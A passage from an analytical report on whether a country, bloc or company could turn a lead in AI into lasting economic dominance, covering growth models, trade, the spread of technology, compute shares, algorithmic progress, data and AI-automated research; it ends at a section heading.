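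AI suppliers may be able to gain political influence more easily than any single campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that control those models could decide which positions the models produce arguments for. To gain influence this way, a company would need a large market share more than a large technical lead, and it could lose that share if users noticed the bias and had a good alternative.

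## Could a leader outgrow the rest of the world?

An actor might come to dominate its rivals without fighting them or capturing a government. If its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough, it would end up producing most of the world's output. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, by the MTAIR researchers, describes this route. It assumes that the leading AI project grows until it produces more than half of world output, without seizing resources, influencing people or attacking opponents. The paper's upper bound on the required lead comes from this route, since an actor that also used force or manipulation could presumably dominate with a smaller lead.

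### How long the lead must last

The MTAIR researchers compare how long the project would take to pass half of world output with how long its time lead will last. The first of these is easy to calculate if nobody else grows. Suppose an actor starts with a share s of world output and doubles its output every d years. After n doublings it produces s × 2ⁿ, and it draws level with everyone else when that equals 1 − s. So

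doublings needed = log₂((1 − s) / s)

and the lead must last d times that number of years. The last column below shows how fast the leader's output would have to double if its lead were six and a half months, roughly the American lead over China:

| Starting share of world output | Doublings needed | Time needed if output doubles every year | Doubling time needed with a lead of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
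| 25% | 1.6 | 1.6 years | 4.1 months |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.2 years | 2.1 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 years | 20 days |

A leader's starting share of world output matters less than one might expect. A company with 0.1% is 1/250 the size of a country with 25%, but it needs only about six times as many doublings to overtake the rest of the world.

In reality the rest of the world would grow too. If the leader's output doubles every year and everyone else's doubles every two years, the ratio between them doubles only every two years, so the leader needs twice as long as it would if everyone else's output stayed flat. The MTAIR researchers assume for simplicity that the project grows about as fast as the economy does after human-level AI arrives. That growth can raise the project's share only until others get the technology and grow at the same rate.

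### Why a larger economy might pull away

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative and tentative, offers a reason why the leader might keep growing faster. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Under this kind of exponential growth, being larger does not make an economy grow faster. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century.

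Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country can't manufacture people, but it could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with a hyperbolic formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), the *blow-up time*. No real economy would reach infinite output. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarizes a review by Trammell and Korinek, who conclude that such growth is possible only until production runs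 into limits such as energy or land.

Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and the follower with 40%, and they neither trade nor learn from each other:

| Point on the leader's path | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Halfway to its blow-up time | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Nine tenths of the way | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 hundredths of the way | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

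Most of the leader's gain comes late. A leader that starts out growing at 3% a year is 33 years from its blow-up time. Its share rises by 7 points in the first 17 years and by 12 points in the three years before the last row. By the third row it is growing at about 30% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown, and by the last row at about 300%.

In this example, the follower reaches an output of 60 about 17 years after the leader did and stays 17 years behind, but as growth speeds up, the same lag means a larger gap in output. Davidson gives a similar example of a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the follower's, which at 3% growth puts it 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. A six-month lead would produce the same 128-fold gap only if output doubled every 26 days. Davidson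 finds it plausible that infrastructure could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

This argument resembles Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars on a motorway ramp, and it can fail in the same way, because the leader's time lead shrinks whenever something pushes both economies forward equally. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models how such a temporary lead could become lasting dominance.

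### Trade and supply chains

In the formula, a country's growth depends only on its own output. But countries trade, so Davidson thinks the trading bloc is the right unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. He also doubts that it could bargain for a larger share, because its threat to stop trading would be weak if isolation meant falling behind. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading without being outgrown.

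Davidson thinks a lead in AI could by itself take a country past half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce 73% of the total. China, starting at 1:4, would reach two thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, though, since its rise took four centuries and left it with only 8%.

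An alliance could start just above half. Davidson's rough figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so if any one of them left, the rest would fall below half unless they recruited another member.

A bare majority may also give a bloc little advantage. By the same formula, a bloc that starts with 51% of world output has only 58% when its own output has grown tenfold, and 84% when it has grown a hundredfold. If energy or land stopped growth after a tenfold increase, that bloc would never dominate, but one that started with 60% would reach 86%.

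Another difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs. Making computer chips takes many steps in different countries and requires machines from the Dutch company ASML that American firms could not quickly replace. Davidson replies that a leader could still withstand cutting off trade. If everyone's output fell by two thirds, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If output was doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss. It could also cut trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get a deal that preserved its advantage.

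This reply assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. If a leader with 60% of total output lost two thirds of it and the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would produce the same amount. Suppliers could also demand a high price for their help. In a later discussion of the post, Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower, and that going to ASML's suppliers instead would delay the leader by many months.

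### Copying the leader

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Inventing is harder than copying, which is why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century while adopting existing technology. To outgrow the world, a leader would have to stop others from copying it, which Davidson thinks could be extremely hard.

One reason a leader might not outgrow the rest of the world is that its companies would profit by spreading its technology. AI could supply the United States with a huge amount of mental work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers. In Germany, for example, manufacturers' staff would follow the AI's instructions to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation there. Each sale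 would make both countries richer but reduce America's share of future output, and the seller would have no reason to care about that share.

To outgrow the world, the American government would therefore have to block many profitable sales, making its own people poorer in the short run. Davidson doubts that it would do this to fellow democracies. He thinks the effort is more likely to come from a small group that had seized power in a coup, or from an American-led bloc that extended today's controls on chip exports to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop diffusion, and he doesn't know whether it would make that effort.

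In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader who is evidently Kokotajlo (he cites the 2019 post on soft takeoff as his own) argued that diffusion would be too slow to matter. If the leader progressed 100 times faster than normal, he said, human engineers abroad would still need months or years to take apart its products and work out how to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying.

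Their disagreement turned out to be about how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superintelligence. Extrapolating from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, he guessed that a follower six months behind would do research about 100 times more slowly, though he called the scenario an "extremely unconfident best guess". Davidson conceded that copying might well be too slow against a lead like that. But he expects software improvements to run out eventually, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed years to build up its industry, the followers would have time to catch up.

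The outcome depends heavily on how fast factories and robots can multiply. Six months of extra growth makes the leader's stock of physical capital 1.4 times as large if capital doubles every year, but 64 times as large if it doubles every month. Kokotajlo thinks that with a six-month lead in a fast takeoff, even Israel might outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He admitted that the example would not work if the United States had more than ten times Israel's compute, because the United States would catch up too quickly.

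### Would the winners stay together?

People might refuse to join a bloc that could outgrow the rest of the world if they foresaw that some of its members could later do the same to them. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25, and so on.

Davidson finds two replies especially convincing. Members who share an ideology, such as democracy, may have no comparable reason to split later. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. The second reply holds only if the government stays in charge. Another reader of the post asked what would keep it in charge if a small elite owned most of the wealth and everyone else was relatively poor. An elite that no longer needed its fellow citizens' labour might find it easier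 to exclude them than to exclude another country.

### A company against the world

Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the rest of the world, although he considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. That would give it nearly all the world's mental labour. But it would also need to acquire most of the world's factories, machines and robots before a rival matched its AI.

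The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and then has nine months before its monopoly ends. To overtake the rest of the world, it needs nine doublings ($1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion), so its capital must double every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after human-level AI arrives. At that rate, nine doublings would take about nine years.

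The deadline matters because people learn to produce better by producing. If the rest of the world got equally good AI while it still had more capital, it would build more in its next doubling than the company ever had, learn more from doing so, and start to grow faster. Readers persuaded Davidson that his original calculation was too pessimistic, because the company's capital doesn't have to double monthly from the start. If the pace of growth doubled with every three doublings of capital, an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough. He also came to think the time should be counted from a later point, when software improvement runs out, because by then the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots.

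In Davidson's revised scenario, the company has a lead of about six months and only $250 billion of capital. Its capital would have to double almost 11 times to pass $400 trillion, or once every 17 days on average. If growth accelerated as in the previous example, the first doubling could take about six weeks, longer than the one month Davidson assumes. He would still bet against the company, even on economic grounds alone.

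A company has one advantage over a country in that it can refuse any sale that would help its competitors catch up. But a government would have strong reasons to intervene before a company on its territory owned more industry than the rest of the world. Other governments could also tax whatever the company built in their countries.

### Resources in space

A leader could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a leader that captured the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, if it didn't run out of raw materials first. Davidson asks whether a country could take almost all of this energy without already dominating the world economy.

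If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the solar system, space would not change its relative position. Other countries would have good reason to insist on their share, since losing it would leave them at the leader's mercy. But the first country to arrive might be able to take nearly everything, or might persuade the others to accept its claim by committing to respect their sovereignty on Earth. Davidson leaves open which is more likely.

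Even dividing the solar system's energy in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country is far ahead in technology and briefly produces 90% of world output. Once its technology can improve no further, the others eventually catch up. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, the others will have equally good technology but together only a ninth as much energy.

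A country that owned most of the world economy might still be unable to dominate the others. Winter-Levy raised his argument about nuclear deterrence with Davidson, using the example of North Korea, whose economy is about a thousandth the size of America's. If he is right, dominating a nuclear power could take more than half of world output. Davidson accepted that his post had overlooked this, but replied that a country with such an economic lead would eventually have the technology to disarm its rivals. Another reader suggested that a country with most of its industry in space would have little to fear from nuclear weapons, though its people on Earth would still be vulnerable.

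### Will growth accelerate at all?

Most economists don't expect the growth this route needs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters about how AI would affect the American economy. The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5% a year. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

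*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, gives the economists' 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario, which is wide, at 1% to 7%. They gave that scenario a 14% chance. Some of them noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, and that power plants and robot factories take years to build. The lack of precedent is weak evidence against Davidson, because no economy has been able to manufacture its own workers. The objection about construction is stronger, because his argument depends on machines multiplying quickly.

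A more detailed case for slow growth rests on *weak links*, tasks that hold back everything else because machines can't yet do them. In a simple version, every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If AI does half of the work for free, the people it replaces can move to the other half, and output doubles. If it does 90%, output rises tenfold, and if it does 99%, a hundredfold. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth therefore requires automating the vast majority of weak links. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output in the model from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) is only 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth is perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

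These results depend on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks. In the fastest of Jones's scenarios, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Davidson's argument requires growth of around 40% a year, enough to double output about every two years. In a model from *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, growth can explode despite weak links if automation advances fast enough.

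*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, extends the calculation only to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by then and growth reaches 15% a year. At that rate output doubles every five years, so a country with a quarter of world output would need about eight years to overtake the rest, even if no other country grew. The paper gives no probability for this scenario. Its model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so it can't be used to test the feedback between output and robot labour that Davidson relies on.

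A country could substantially increase its share of world output without explosive growth, if growth didn't also speed up elsewhere. Suppose the rest of the world grows by 2.5% a year until 2050. If the United States grew by 3.5% a year, its share would rise from 25% to about 30%. At 7%, the top of the economists' range, it would reach 48%, but only if other countries failed to copy its technology for a quarter of a century.

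## How do compute, data and better algorithms turn into a lead?

To dominate its rivals through AI, an actor usually needs better AI than they have, or more of it. Both come from compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the hardest of the three for a rival to copy, and also the easiest to measure. The United States has about seven times as much of it as China. How long that lead lasts depends on how quickly better algorithms let a follower do the same work with fewer chips, and estimates of that speed vary enormously.

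### What compute buys

Developers use compute to train models, to test new ideas and to run the finished models.

Larger training runs produce better models, but with diminishing returns. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for release date and developer, they found that ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. By that estimate, a model that scores 50% would score 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. The gains shrink partly because no model can score above 100%. But even measured in odds, which have no upper limit, each 2.2-fold increase takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

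Finding better methods also takes compute. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the rest to serve its roughly one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Compute also limits how many copies of a model can run at once, which may matter most for power. By a standard approximation, training a model with N parameters on D tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6 × N × D operations, and producing one token with it takes about 2 × N. The compute for one training run could therefore produce 3 × D tokens, whatever the model's size. If D is 15 trillion, that is 45 trillion tokens. A copy running continuously at 10 tokens a second produces about 315 million tokens a year, so the same compute could keep about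 140,000 copies running for a year. If the training run took three months, its cluster could run about 570,000 copies at once. The real number would be lower, because copies also have to process input and chips generate text less efficiently than they train models.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same compute to run several hundred million copies for a year. His figure is over a thousand times higher because he relied on forecasts in which training a model took far more compute relative to running it.

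A follower might match the leader's model within months, or steal it, but could still run only as many copies as its chips allowed. With a seventh of the compute, it would have one AI engineer or analyst for every seven of the leader's. This gives the leader a large advantage in work that can be divided up, such as searching software for flaws. The advantage is smaller on a problem the model can't solve, since seven copies may do no better than one.

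The number of chips is only a rough guide to how many copies of an AI can run, because running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the year to late 2026, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million, growing 3.3 times a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

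JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

The developers of the leading American models use less than half of the world's compute:

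| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

A company can increase its compute faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of that total. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. But this can't last. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year,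 starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which is the sevenfold advantage. Epoch AI put the American and Chinese shares of large computing clusters at about 75% and 15% in May 2025, a fivefold advantage, while 80,000 Hours estimates a sixteenfold advantage. Some of the disagreement comes from smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. A count that omits them overstates the American advantage by about half.

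The gap between the largest sites is wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

China's own production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. In that case, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would have about an eleventh of Nvidia's usable memory and get about a ninth as much compute from each gigabyte, which together give the 1%. Even with as much memory as Nvidia, Huawei would produce only about a ninth of the compute.

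Imports could change the balance faster. In January 2026 a new US rule allowed exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's peak speed and more memory, but TIME reported that Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval. Later that month, according to the Institute for Progress, it said production would restart. Those 250,000 chips would add about an eighth to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of three million H200s in 2026, which would more than double China's compute. China could not produce that much itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

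The American advantage also depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used nearly as much compute as all of China had, yet the Chinese model Kimi K3 outscored Google's best released model in July 2026.

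### How fast do methods improve?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly 3 times a year, so the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose ranges run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

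Part of the disagreement comes from limited data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. The simplest method is to choose a score and find the model that reached it with the least compute each year. This leaves only a handful of models, so one unusual case can change the answer completely, and some estimates of yearly improvement reach 30,000 times. Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that, as a result, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

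Researchers also measure different things when they estimate algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that all put the improvement at a factor of 3 or 4 a year. Two measure the cost of training a model and the third measures the cost of running one, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figure.

The most important distinction for a lead is between progress at the frontier and catching up, which was faster in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Methods that the whole field shared improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Over the 26 months to the end of the data, the compute needed to reach a modest score that the best models had already passed in January 2023 fell 50-fold among major developers, or about 6-fold a year. If smaller developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year.

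Catching up looks faster partly because the measurement compares only the most efficient model of each period, which may be unusually good at that particular test. Followers can also train small models on the output of large ones. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which somebody had to build first. A high catch-up rate therefore shows how quickly a follower can reach a level the leader has already reached, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the follower could overtake.

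### What a compute deficit costs in months

An estimate of algorithmic progress turns a shortage of chips into a delay. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, a follower with 1/g of the leader's compute can match the leader's present results after

12 × log(g) / log(r) months

This assumes that the follower's compute stays the same. If it grows by a factor of h each year, the delay is shorter, because r × h replaces r in the formula. The last two columns below assume that the follower's compute triples every year, as the world's compute did in 2025.

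| Yearly improvement in methods | Tenfold deficit, compute fixed | Tenfold deficit, compute tripling | Sevenfold deficit, compute tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |

China's measured lag of six or seven months fits the last column if methods improve 10- to 16-fold a year. The match could easily be a coincidence, because China's compute may not be tripling, its companies learn from American models, and no company trains a model on a whole country's chips.

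The calculation shows why a leader can have far more compute than a follower and still be only a short time ahead. If the follower's compute tripled every year and methods improved threefold a year, the leader would need 81 times as much compute to stay two years ahead. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would need 900 times as much.

### Do better methods favour whoever has more compute?

The conversion into months treats a better method as equally useful to everyone, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some methods help large training runs much more than small ones.

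The researchers first removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the ones they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes, the total stayed below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

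Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design, at several scales. By Epoch AI's reading, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose from 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 operations. When Gundlach's team extended the trend to 2023 compute levels, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Most of it came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. At 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

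If this is right, a follower with few chips can't count on methods getting 3 times better each year, because much of the measured progress would have come from training existing designs at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an improved kind of Transformer trained on more compute each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A follower that already uses ordinary Transformers would double its efficiency once by switching to the improved kind, and would gain nothing more by waiting.

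*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual assumption is C = A × T. The paper's extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose both sides have algorithms of quality 100, and the leader has 100 units of compute to the follower's 10. Under the usual assumption, the leader's capability is 10,000 and the follower's is 1,000. Under the alternative, the leader still has 10,000 but the follower has only 100, because it lacks the compute to make full use of its algorithms. In that case, raising the quality of the algorithms to 1,000 would help neither side until it got more compute.

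The same paper suggests another explanation for the experiments' results. Developers may have invented methods that suit large scales because they were building larger models every year. A follower with few chips might look for methods that work well at small scale and find some that the leader had no reason to seek.

The evidence that methods favour large scale is also weak. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the study covers no methods introduced after 2023. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for a similar effect in data on published models and found it negligible. But newer models also tend to be larger, so such data can't easily separate better methods from greater scale. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change between 2022 and 2025 in how much extra compute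 improved a model. Developers with a lot of compute may have gained more than others from the Transformer, which dates from 2017, but not from recent methods.

### How much is secret method?

The leader may also have methods that its rivals don't know, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold from the best model at the start of their data to the best at the end, while shared methods brought a 7.5-fold gain. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

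The figures don't fully support this conclusion. Compute explains most of the improvement between 2023 and 2025 because it grew so much in those years, but a lead is a difference between rivals at one moment, when their compute differs much less. By the paper's estimate, a developer with three times its rival's compute would raise the odds of a right answer by less than 50%. If the rival's methods were more than three times as efficient, it would outscore that developer despite having less compute.

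Efficiency differences of that size seem to be common. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. But the estimates are nearly useless for the companies at the frontier. OpenAI's advantage over small developers is estimated at about 10-fold, with a 95% range, calculated from the published error, of 0.2-fold to more than 500-fold. The compute figures for the largest closed models are themselves outside estimates.

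DeepSeek had the smallest estimated advantage of the major developers, so these results don't support the idea that a shortage of chips makes developers unusually efficient. But the study excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek's best-known success was a reasoning model.

OpenAI also shows how a company can improve its models without a larger initial training run. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its flagship models on the same base model, GPT-4o, for 18 months. The improvements came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. These stages also use a great deal of compute, so compute still matters, but later in training.

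Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms, because a company with more chips can run more experiments. Anthropic is a compute-rich American company that supports export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Gundlach and colleagues give an independent reason to take the argument seriously. If a method shows its value only at large scale, a developer without a large cluster may test it, see little benefit and abandon it.

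### Data that everyone has and data that rivals can't copy

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress is better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data account for most of it. Patel and Han tested a version of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

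Patel and Han's training runs used at most 10^19 operations, and they tested the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a mixture of good and bad text. They also point out that better designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment couldn't measure.

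Public text gives nobody a lasting lead. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, which a follower can download. Selecting text well can make up for having a much smaller model. Stanford HAI credits good selection for the results of OLMo 3.1 Think, which performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The leader may keep its selection methods secret, but a follower can look for its own.

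Other data are harder to get. Companies collect conversations with their users, pay experts to write and grade answers, and build *training environments*, simulated tasks in which a model can practise and receive a score. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. They spend much more on compute, but that doesn't show whether compute or data contributes more to their lead. A company's spending on expert answers shows how much it values getting more of them, but its most valuable data might come from users at almost no cost.

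Private data is not always exclusive. A firm that sells expert answers or training environments to one developer can sell similar ones to another, and a rival can collect some of the leader's knowledge by querying its models. Records of what users do are better protected, and OpenAI has about a billion users, but there is very little public evidence on how much these records improve a model. JPMorganChase expects China to gain data by spreading its cheap models through its own economy and the developing world. But many of those models are open-weight, and a developer gets no data directly from people who run its model on their own computers.

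Private data would matter most if AI had to see each job done many times before it could do the job itself. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. If that were true, a developer whose AI already worked in thousands of companies would have a head start that a rival couldn't remove by buying chips. The essay argues that this need probably wouldn't stop AI progress from accelerating. If future systems can learn a job from a few examples, as people do, a rival will need far fewer records to catch up.

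## Would AI that does AI research widen the gap?

If a leader's AI could do AI research, the leader would improve faster than a follower whose AI couldn't, and the capability gap would grow. The lead in time would not necessarily grow, because the follower might automate its own research a few months later and speed up just as much. AI already does a large share of the work at the leading American companies, but estimates suggest it doesn't yet speed up research enough to make progress accelerate on its own.

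### When progress accelerates

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The reasoning is that better AI does more research, which produces better AI, which does still more research. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that this could stop the explosion even if AI did all the research.

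Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider whether the loop could overcome these diminishing returns without more chips. The answer depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

Suppose AI does all the research, and a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips whenever its software becomes twice as efficient. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the number of AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much effort, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. If r is 1.2, the number of researchers grows 2.3-fold and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If r is 0.8, the number grows only 1.7-fold and the next doubling takes 15% longer.

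Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate r by starting with data on computer vision and making a series of adjustments:

| Evidence or adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
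| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger computers to design new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least at first. Only the first row was measured directly, and the adjustments are large compared with the difference between 1.2 and 1. Without the first adjustment, which doubles the estimate, r would be below 1 by the fifth row.

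Fast progress at a leading company doesn't show that r is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, and finds that improvements can start to amplify one another before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without this amplification, for example if a company's researchers are very productive.

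### How fast and how far

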